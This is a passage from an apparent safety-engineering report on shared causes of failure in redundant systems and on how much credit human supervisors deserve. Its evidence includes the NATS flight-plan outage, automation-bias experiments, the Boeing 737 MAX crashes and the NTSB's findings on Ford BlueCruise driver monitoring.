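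Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. That average needs careful reading because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting easily removes such an outlier. Voting could not remove the mistakes that many programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times. The experiment also covered only one task.

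Language models from different providers also choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would explain, according to other research reviewed in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), so using several suppliers can make a system look more diverse than it is. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a comparison of many pairs of models in which more capable models had more correlated errors. More capable models also make fewer errors, so joint failures may still become rarer. But an operator that buys the two best models may get less independence than it expects. Methods for measuring the problem are still immature, and *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) presents its work as a starting point for research on it.

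For vehicles, Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose measuring how much detectors' errors overlap before choosing a voting rule. They measure coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector gets right, and certainty, the share that all of them get right. Suppose a scene contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. If two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, coverage is two-thirds and certainty is one-third. The reliability of the combination lies between those two figures under any voting rule, and voting cannot recover the dog because both detectors missed it.

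An assessor can therefore run every detector on the same recordings and examine what all of them missed. The averages alone are not enough, since they count a missed pedestrian the same as a missed parked car. A voting rule that accepts any object reported by at least one detector will find the bicycle but will also pass on every detector's false alarms, and false alarms were the reason Uber delayed its emergency braking.

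### What different sensors and simple monitors add

A second camera can help if the first is dirty or badly placed, but darkness and glare may affect both. Radar depends on reflected radio waves, so it has different weaknesses. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, consider a car that allows hands-free driving only on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly accepts a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. Based on a hazard analysis, they call for cross-checks between different types of sensor to prevent this, but they do not measure the benefit.

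The Tempe crash provides some evidence. In most of Volvo's simulations, the car's factory-fitted system avoided the collision that Uber's failed to prevent. The simulations do not separate the effect of Volvo's sensors from that of its software. Uber's radar detected the pedestrian in time but its software misjudged her path, which suggests that sensors alone would not have been enough. Diverse sensors, such as a camera and a radar, still depend on a single channel when one program combines their data.

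A monitor with a few fixed rules can serve as a backup that does not depend on machine learning. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes a "Guardian Angel", a conventional system that runs in parallel with the AI. The AI operates the equipment while conditions stay within set limits, and a switch transfers control to the conventional system when the risk rises. Engineers can then focus their safety case on the simpler conventional system and let the AI optimise performance inside the limits.

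This design concept has not been tested in a trial, and its independence depends on the switch. If the switch relies on the AI's own estimate of its certainty, the AI will keep control when it is confident but wrong. Similarly, a fixed speed limiter does not protect against a false speed reading if it uses the same sensor as the AI. Simple checks can also stop a service they are meant to protect, as happened to British air traffic control in 2023.

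### The UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

NATS is the UK's main air traffic control provider. Its flight plan system takes each plan an airline files, finds the part of the route in UK airspace and sends the details to controllers' workstations. At 8:32 a.m. on Monday 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. Within about 20 seconds, both the primary system and its backup had stopped. This account follows the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel that the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) appointed.

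The airline's plan was valid. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans across Europe, had converted it to a standard format and added extra waypoints, the named positions that define a route. The NATS software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then searched for the point where it would leave. It rejected two waypoints that Eurocontrol had added because they did not appear in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had also added the third, Deauville in France (code DVL), but the original plan contained the same code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same place, so it placed the aircraft's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

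The primary system detected an impossible result while processing a flight plan, raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that corrupt data would not reach controllers. The backup took over at once, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected for the same reason. The two systems had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran identical software on identical hardware. Both NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware failures and failed connections. It could cover those failures, but offered no protection against a fault in the shared software.

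NATS uses diverse software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. It told the panel that cost was the main obstacle to doing the same elsewhere, and neither it nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of another air traffic provider that used diverse software for flight plans. A cheaper measure might have been enough. The panel thought the system should have been designed to set aside the flight plan that caused the error, and Frequentis Comsoft agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have received data that had just stopped the primary. NATS replied that the software could not tell whether one plan was bad or many, so stopping was the safest response. Both arguments have some merit, but a system designed to stop on any unexplained error needs a backup that will not stop on the same error.

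The repair was slow partly because the bad plan stayed at the front of the queue, so the system received it again and stopped each time engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer then found the solution in about 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 2:27 p.m.

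Until then, the only fallback was for staff at the Swanwick control centre to enter flight plans by hand. They had seven terminals, which they normally used to correct the few plans that the system rejected. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with the 700 to 800 an hour needed on a typical busy day, so manual entry could handle roughly 8% of the load. Controllers' computers held flight data for only the next four hours, and the stored data became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height. Staff therefore gave priority to updating flights already in the air. NATS limited traffic across UK airspace to 360 flights an hour at 11 a.m., then to 60 at around 12:30 p.m. and to 30 from 1 p.m. It lifted the last restrictions at 6:03 p.m.

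Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The fallback protected aircraft by keeping most of them on the ground, which disrupted more than 700,000 passengers and others and cost a total of £75 million to £100 million by the panel's estimate. NATS estimated that processing 80% of the normal load by hand would require about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year. It also expected that much manual typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted this case against full manual cover but recommended that NATS look for smaller improvements. The failure cost as much as seven to nine years of the extra staffing, so an operator should not reject such a fallback on annual cost alone.

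According to an addendum to the review, a control had disappeared without anyone at NATS knowing it existed. In tests in June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 software contained a separate check that would have sent the nonsensical plan to staff and carried on with the others. Frequentis Comsoft substantially rewrote the software in 2021 for a change to Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had never listed the check as a requirement to test, and the CAA had not audited the change because it considered a significant safety risk unlikely.

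### A checklist of shared causes

An assessor should decide how much safety credit to give a backup separately for each cause of failure. Safety credit is the reduction in risk that an assessment assumes a control will deliver. The second NATS system, for example, deserved credit against a power cut but none against a programming fault. If the answer to a question in the middle column of the table below is "yes", the assessor should count the channels as one for that cause until a test shows otherwise. Tests that introduce faults should be run on a simulator or an offline copy, never on a vehicle or network in service.

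Shared data needs particular attention because an error in it can mislead every checker, however many there are. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) explains that a vote among AI agents does not help when they all use the same faulty evidence. Shared definitions can cause the same problem. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) examines a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly independent checks imported the same constants, so they could never disagree about a status code. Reading the documentation for the data fields, which did not involve comparing the two checks, helped expose the errors.

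| Possible shared cause | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Can one bad message, definition or gap in training data affect both channels? | Send a valid but unusual message to the main system and see whether the backup processes it too. For learned systems, list the hazards that every channel missed |
| Sensors | Do both channels depend on the same instrument, or on instruments that the same weather defeats? | Trace each reading to its source, then block that source and record which controls are affected |
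| Maps | Do both use the same map, chart or list of place names? | Put a known error in a test copy and see whether anything detects it |
| Power | Do they share a supply, fuse, cooling system or equipment room? | Switch off each supply in turn under normal load |
| Communications | Do they share a cable, antenna, network or mobile operator? | Disconnect each link, and also corrupt or delay its data without cutting it |
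| Software updates | Do both channels receive the same release at the same time? | Update one first, and repeat old tests on the new version, including tests for faults that have never occurred |
| Supplier | Do they share a manufacturer, code library or underlying AI model? | Ask for a list of components from each supplier, and find out whether both repairs would depend on the same few experts |
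| The human checker's screen | Does the person see only what the main system has processed? | Show a believable false value in a simulator and see whether the person has, and uses, another source |

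## Estimating how often a person will catch an automated failure

Many safety assessments treat the person who supervises an autonomous function as a second channel. If the function misses one hazard in 10,000 and the person catches 90% of those misses, one hazard in 100,000 gets through. More generally, if m is the chance that the function misses a hazard, and c is the chance that the person catches a hazard the function has missed, the share that gets through is

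m × (1 − c)

The supervisor's catch rate, c, can fall when the function's miss rate, m, falls, because people decide how closely to watch a function partly from how well it has worked so far. Suppose a function misses one hazard in 10,000 and its supervisor catches 90% of those misses, so one hazard in 100,000 gets through. An upgrade then reduces the misses to one in 100,000, and the supervisor, who now hardly ever sees a miss, ends up catching none. One hazard in 100,000 still gets through, but an assessor who left c at 90% would report one in a million.

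| Function misses one hazard in | Person catches | One hazard gets through in |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% of misses | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 200,000 |
| 100,000 | None | 100,000 |

Smaller drops in the catch rate can also cancel an improvement in the automated function. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, five times as many of the function's misses go uncaught, so even an upgrade that halved those misses would leave two and a half times as many uncaught as before. Unlike a person, a spare computer does not perform worse after the main one has run reliably for a year.

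An operator can rarely observe c, the fraction of automated failures that a person catches, in ordinary service. If a function meets 1,000 hazards a year and misses one in 10,000, its supervisor has a miss to catch about once every ten years. Most of what researchers know about c therefore comes from experiments in which they make the automation fail far more often.

### Why Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor

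*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising automation is hard even for skilled and willing people. It deals mainly with process plants, such as chemical works, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators with the rest, which usually included watching the automation and taking over when it failed. The irony is that a designer who regards people as unreliable ends up depending on them at the most difficult moments.

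Her first point concerns attention. Earlier vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the monitoring has to be done with an alarm, but somebody must then notice when the alarm is faulty. Making people keep a log does not solve this, because they can write numbers down without taking them in, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their hourly positions twelve years later.

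The supervisor also has to know what correct behaviour looks like. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check each decision as the computer makes it. The supervisor can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the supervisor's judgement is a poor basis for overruling it.

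A person taking over from automation needs up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must step in within seconds has had no such preparation and may also be out of practice. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, so the person learns of the problem only once it is out of control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to make their failures obvious.

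### Steady reliability and missed failures

Bainbridge's paper contained no experiment, but a group at the Catholic University of America later tested part of its argument. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation in which they used a joystick to keep a target centred, moved fuel between tanks and supervised four gauges. The automation normally detected and corrected gauge faults, but when it missed one, the person had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

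Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some people, the automation caught the same number in every block: 14 for half of them and 9 for the other half. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Both groups therefore had the same number of failures to catch on average, but differed in how steady the automation was.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the people with variable automation caught more of the failures, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. The people with steady automation continued to catch few. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off the gauge automation, and the steady-automation group improved but did not catch up. The researchers, borrowing from the psychologist Ellen Langer, explain that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and do not revise that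 view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the same pattern in 1993, with a substantial gap after about 20 minutes. The gap disappeared when supervising the gauges was the only task, and people then detected failures very efficiently whether the automation was steady or not. The faults were evidently easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do. This does not contradict Bainbridge's point about vigilance, because a gauge went wrong about every 40 seconds, which gave people far more to look at than an officer has on a quiet night watch.

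Even the more reliable version of the automation missed one fault in eight. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but did not test this.

### Errors of omission and commission

Researchers call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not report it, and an error of commission when the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid despite contradictory information.

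*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on several years of work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both in 80 students. Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes, tracking a target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to waypoints on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid was imperfect but said the gauges and other instruments were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

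Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3%) of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments were on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid still helped overall because it was right most of the time. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But their remaining errors were concentrated on the events where the aid was wrong, and a count of correct answers does not show whether those events are the dangerous ones.

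An assessor who tested people working alone would have found that they missed 3% of these events. Multiplying that by the 6% of events that the aid failed to announce gives an estimate that both the aid and the person would miss 0.18% of all events. They actually missed about 2.4%, more than 13 times as many. The calculation should therefore use only a catch rate measured with the automation running.

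Excessive trust does not adequately explain the misses. Students with the aid underestimated it, estimating that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still relied on its silence. They also reported as much effort as the students without an aid. A supervisor who knows that the automation makes mistakes may therefore deserve no more safety credit than one who does not.

### Whether a second person helps

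If two people each miss 40% of the automation's failures, and do so independently, both will miss only 16% of them. This is the argument for adding a second watchkeeper. But Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone and found that crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation did not report, and just as likely to follow instructions that other information contradicted.

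In the same experiment, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A plausible reason is that trained people can question a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to check when the automation fails silently.

One cause of the disappointing result for crews may be that each person relies on the other. In a 2018 experiment, Cymek found that people who believed a partner was monitoring the same automation checked it less than people working alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Adding a second person can therefore lower the first person's catch rate, so an assessor who squares one person's miss rate to estimate the miss rate of a pair may be counting a benefit that does not exist.

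A second person can still be useful. Uber's second operator, for example, did more than watch for the same hazards as the driver. An assessor can credit such functions separately if someone has checked that the second person performs them.

### From students to professionals

Professionals should catch more failures than students in a laboratory, who have little training and no lives depending on them. But the experiments used failures every few minutes, which ought to have kept the students more alert than a ship's officer whose equipment has worked well for years. These differences affect the catch rate in opposite directions, and no simple correction turns a laboratory figure into one for a working bridge or cockpit.

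Professionals do make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots used to highly automated cockpits, in simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this link only by going back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

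Some of the pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An assessor who estimates the catch rate by asking crews what they check could therefore get sincere but wrong answers. Seniority is not a safe reason to raise the estimate either, since other work by Mosier's group found experienced pilots more susceptible to errors of omission.

Some evidence comes from medicine. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) drew on their study of clinicians who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious areas. Earlier studies had found that the software helped or made no difference on average. The new analysis showed that the average hid two opposite effects: the software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases. Some readers who made more errors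 with the software said they distrusted it.

Alberdi and colleagues describe several ways in which this could happen. A reader may search the rest of the image less thoroughly, or may treat the absence of a mark as evidence that an area is healthy, although the designers never meant it that way. A reader may also become less cautious about borderline features and wait to see whether the computer marks them. Software that marks more real cancers usually produces more false marks too, and dismissing those leaves the reader less time and concentration for the search. In that case, making the software more sensitive causes the reader to miss more cancers even without overreliance.

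More recent AI aids have the same problem. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced followed the recommendations more often. In transport, *The Role of Emerging Technologies in Transportation Safety* (Ziakkas, Plioutsias and Henneberry, 2026) warns that a good record can conceal an AI system's limits in unusual situations, and that people may be slow to notice when a system goes wrong gradually. The paper synthesises literature and regulations but reports no new measurements, so it supports the concern without supplying a value for c.

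How often a person catches a failure also depends on the kind of automation. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation improved performance while it worked but harmed it when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond helping people interpret information and began to select the action. Autopilots and self-driving cars are well past that point, so a catch rate from an experiment with a warning system may be too high for them.

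### The dispute over complacency

Several researchers object to calling missed failures complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can call a person's monitoring insufficient without first working out how much would have been optimal. Suppose an officer checks the ship's position against the shore every 20 minutes, and a navigation fault takes 10 minutes to put the ship in danger. The officer will catch half of such faults in time. A missed fault alone doesn't show whether that schedule is bad or the best one available to somebody who also has to watch for traffic.

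Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a different complaint, that "complacency" relabels what happened without explaining it. If investigators infer complacency from a missed failure, they cannot then cite it as the cause of the miss. The word also implies that the person is to blame. Alberdi and colleagues report Moray's view that the tool is often at fault, and Wickens and Dixon's suggestion that people knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save effort for other tasks.

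Skitka's two groups had the same events and the same accurate instruments, but only one had the aid, so the aid caused the extra misses, whatever the effect is called. The gauge experiment offers a rough test of whether people divide their attention optimally. A person who did so would check more often when the automation misses 7 faults in 16 than when it misses 2. Yet among people whose automation had constant reliability, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the two levels. This looks more like habit than calculation, although the subgroups were small and the researchers inferred attention from key presses.

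The critics are right that a missed warning in an accident report is not enough to establish complacency. But the dispute matters less for estimating c, because an assessor needs to know how often people catch failures under the conditions of the operation. A low rate may reflect a poor attitude or a sensible use of limited attention. The explanation affects the remedy and whether anybody deserves blame, but the same number of hazards gets through.

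### The Boeing 737 MAX

People can also fail to stop an automated function that they are actively fighting, as happened in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Those crashes showed how an assumption about human response can affect a machine's design.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. It acted when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors was enough. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

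On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few of these pushes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, one sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the other, and all 157 people aboard died. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) takes these details from preliminary findings, because the Indonesian and Ethiopian authorities were still investigating. When the NTSB released the report, it stressed that it had examined the certification assumptions and not the pilots' actions.

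Boeing had foreseen that MCAS might activate when it should not. It classified this hazard as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". In doing so, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes disconnecting the electric trim with two cutout switches.

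The assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure was a large safety credit, because a failure's classification determines how strict the equipment requirements are. Without that credit, Boeing would have found it hard to justify a "major" classification for MCAS, given the rule against catastrophic single failures. The assumed pilot response in effect served in place of a comparison with the second sensor.

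Boeing tested its assumption about how pilots would respond by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement. In the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first while pulling back against the controls. The faulty sensor both created the hazard and made it harder to recognise, which amounts to a common-cause failure of the machine and the people meant to correct it.

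A different crew had encountered the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements they noticed the pattern, and the captain used the cutout switches. He switched the trim back on, saw the problem return almost at once, switched it off again and finished the flight by trimming manually. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them too, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder showed electric trim again, a sign that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS then acted once more.

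The NTSB concluded that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. Three flights cannot provide a catch rate, particularly when investigators examined two of them because they crashed. They do show that a response pilots gave readily in a simpler simulation was not dependable when the whole fault was present.

Boeing used the same assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB therefore aimed most of its seven recommendations at the certification system as a whole. It asked the FAA to make Boeing and other manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, and change designs, procedures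 or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to tell other regulators about the problem, develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and require their use. In its last two recommendations, it asked for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first, and then for a requirement to install such systems.

### Setting a limit on credit

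Process industries are more cautious. In layers-of-protection analysis, analysts commonly credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which assumes that the operator fails at least one time in ten. They usually allow even this only if the alarm does not depend on the equipment that has failed, the operator has a written and practised response, and there is enough time to carry it out, typically ten minutes or more. An assessor following this convention could therefore claim no more than the 90% catch rate in the opening example.

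None of the three transport cases would have qualified for that credit. The Tempe operator had too little time, and the Royal Majesty's position alarm was not independent of the equipment that had failed. The 737 MAX pilots received many alerts, but the fault itself triggered them and they did not identify the right response. The pilots also had only seconds between MCAS commands.

Bainbridge wrote that manual shutdown is reasonable if the process needs no intervention for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. For somewhat faster failures, people can gain time with responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, the plant should not be built.

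The table below gives starting points for an assessment, based on this evidence. They are judgements, not limits from any standard, and good test results from the operation itself should override them.

| Situation | Starting credit for the person |
|---|---|
| Harm follows within a few seconds | None |
| There is time, but the person must notice the failure without an alarm | None until tests with the automation running show a catch rate |
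| There is time, an independent alarm and one well-practised response | Up to tenfold |
| The fault sets off several alerts, or affects what the person sees | Only what simulator tests of the complete fault support |
| A second person watches the same display | Nothing beyond the credit for the first |

Setting c to zero first shows whether the operation would meet its safety target without the person. If it would, the person adds further protection. If not, the formula gives the share of misses the person must catch. For example, if the target is that no more than one hazard in 50,000 gets through, and the function misses one in 10,000, the person must catch at least 80% of the misses. The students in Skitka's experiment caught 59% of the events that their aid failed to announce. At that rate, about one hazard in 25,000 would get through, about twice as many as the target allows.

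A person can contribute to safety even when the calculation gives them no credit. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's paper, argues that the variability of human performance is an indispensable asset and that few common safety measures would work without it. The Lion Air captain who switched the trim back on, saw the fault return and switched it off again was experimenting in a way that was not planned in any checklist. An assessor cannot reliably quantify such ingenuity in advance, but an operation that removes the person will still lose it.

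## Keeping operators attentive and measuring whether they are

If an operation relies on a person to catch failures of the automation, someone has to keep that person attentive and check whether this works. Most of the field evidence comes from cars with partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. Carmakers have tried reminders, cameras and penalties to keep drivers watching. In two fatal crashes in early 2024, a camera system monitoring the driver's face classified the driver as attentive until impact.

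### The two BlueCruise crashes

Both crashes in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, in the mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on Ford-approved highways.

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It hit a Hyundai whose driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota to help, and the drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota both died. Neither Ford recorded any braking or evasive steering by the driver or the automation before impact.

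The NTSB found that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The evidence is stronger for the San Antonio driver. He had owned the car from new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and he showed no signs of intoxication. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The road was lit and straight, and he had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had avoided it with a quick lane change. The car also recorded where he was looking, which provides evidence of inattention beyond the missed hazard.

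The Philadelphia crash had several other causes. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, about twice the legal standard of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. Because of the road's shape, she could have seen the stopped cars for at most about five seconds at 71 mph, and she may have had less time because a car in front of her had blocked her view until it swerved around them. A drunk driver at that speed could easily have hit them without any automation. The investigators inferred overreliance from an earlier distraction alert and from the way she seemed to be holding a phone, but they could not interview her or examine the phone.

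In both crashes, the car's collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled the hazard. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed to ignore any vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because it could otherwise mistake a bridge or sign for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual does not mention this. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, activates only when the combined radar and camera data reach a confidence of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stationary Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary car at night and at highway speed.

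An assessor should therefore have given the automation no safety credit for avoiding a stopped car in these conditions. The driver was the only remaining control, and the camera was there to keep the driver attentive.

### How the camera missed the distraction

The Mach-E's driver-monitoring camera sits on top of the steering column and tracks the driver's eyes and head. It works in four steps:

1. The software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instruments or the central screen. Only the windshield counts as attentive.
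2. When the driver has looked elsewhere for five seconds without a break, the car shows a warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds later.
3. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.
4. A look at the windshield lasting as little as 0.2 seconds sets the five-second timer back to zero.

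The San Antonio driver's glances in the last five seconds show the flaw in the fourth step. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He watched the road for only one of the five seconds, and the car covered about 175 feet during his longest look at the screen. But none of his looks away lasted close to five seconds, and every look at the road reset the timer. The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

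NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, advises designers of in-car screens to keep each glance under two seconds, and all of his glances met that limit. But each look away makes drivers slower to notice a hazard afterwards. In a driving-simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking back at the road. Those who had looked inside for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

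He had also received two full alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after he had looked away for at least five seconds. He looked back at the road after each alert, but then looked away again. The investigators calculated that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

The Philadelphia driver apparently defeated the camera in another way. Its software recorded, with high confidence, that her gaze was on the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. But a picture the camera saved two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with a dark rectangular object in her left hand at the top of the steering wheel. The camera could see her face from the steering column, but not what lay between her eyes and the road.

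Investigators tested this in a Mach-E at a Ford site. A man copied the driver's position and held a phone at the top of the wheel. When he looked at the phone, the software classified his gaze as "Front Windshield", whether the phone was upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, the software correctly classified his gaze as "Instruments". The phone was tall enough to raise his line of sight into the attentive zone. The test used one man, three inches taller than the driver, in a stationary car. It shows that she could have used a phone this way without an alert, but not that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, but they would not show app use.

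### Safety systems the driver could leave off

BlueCruise let drivers use hands-free steering even with other safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, switched off. Neither driver in the two crashes had switched off emergency braking, so this did not contribute to either crash. It is still a poor design because it lets drivers remove a separate control on journeys when they are likely to be paying less attention.

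Speed assistance mattered more. The Mach-E has a cruise-control option that reads speed-limit signs and map data and adjusts the car's speed to match. BlueCruise did not require it, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The car does not record whether the option is on. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was traveling at 72 mph, more than 20 mph above the work-zone limit of 45. This inference assumes that the camera had read the signs. If it had not, the option could have been on and still allowed 72 mph, because the car's map showed the old limit of 55. The design allowed that speed in either case. Even with the option on and the signs read correctly, the car could have entered the work zone at 65 mph.

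At 45 mph the driver would have had the stopped cars in view for up to 7.9 seconds, and the Mach-E would have hit them with well under half as much energy. The NTSB also thought the warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at that speed, because the Mach-E had done well in tests at up to about 50 mph.

In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to change the driver monitoring and settings in its new vehicles. The camera system should warn drivers when many short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight, and alert drivers sooner. BlueCruise should run only with emergency braking on, and its speed assistance should allow less speeding. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, along with crash data recording and automatic crash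 notifications to the manufacturer. It asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds that reflect what a whole system can handle. These recommendations would not change cars already on the road.

These recommendations are not binding. The investigators requested answers within 90 days, by 13 July 2026. During the investigation, Ford had defended its handling of stationary objects as a balance between missed hazards and needless braking, and said that the rest of the industry did the same. NHTSA had told the investigators in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write standards for driver monitoring itself, after the engineering body SAE International showed no interest in helping. It presented early research that November, but in the same year it dropped a plan to propose that cars record data on partial automation. NHTSA opened a defect investigation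 of BlueCruise in April 2024 and moved it to a more detailed stage in January 2025.

### What happens when people drive these cars for longer

Two crashes cannot show how common such behaviour is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has studied crash rates and the behaviour of ordinary drivers.

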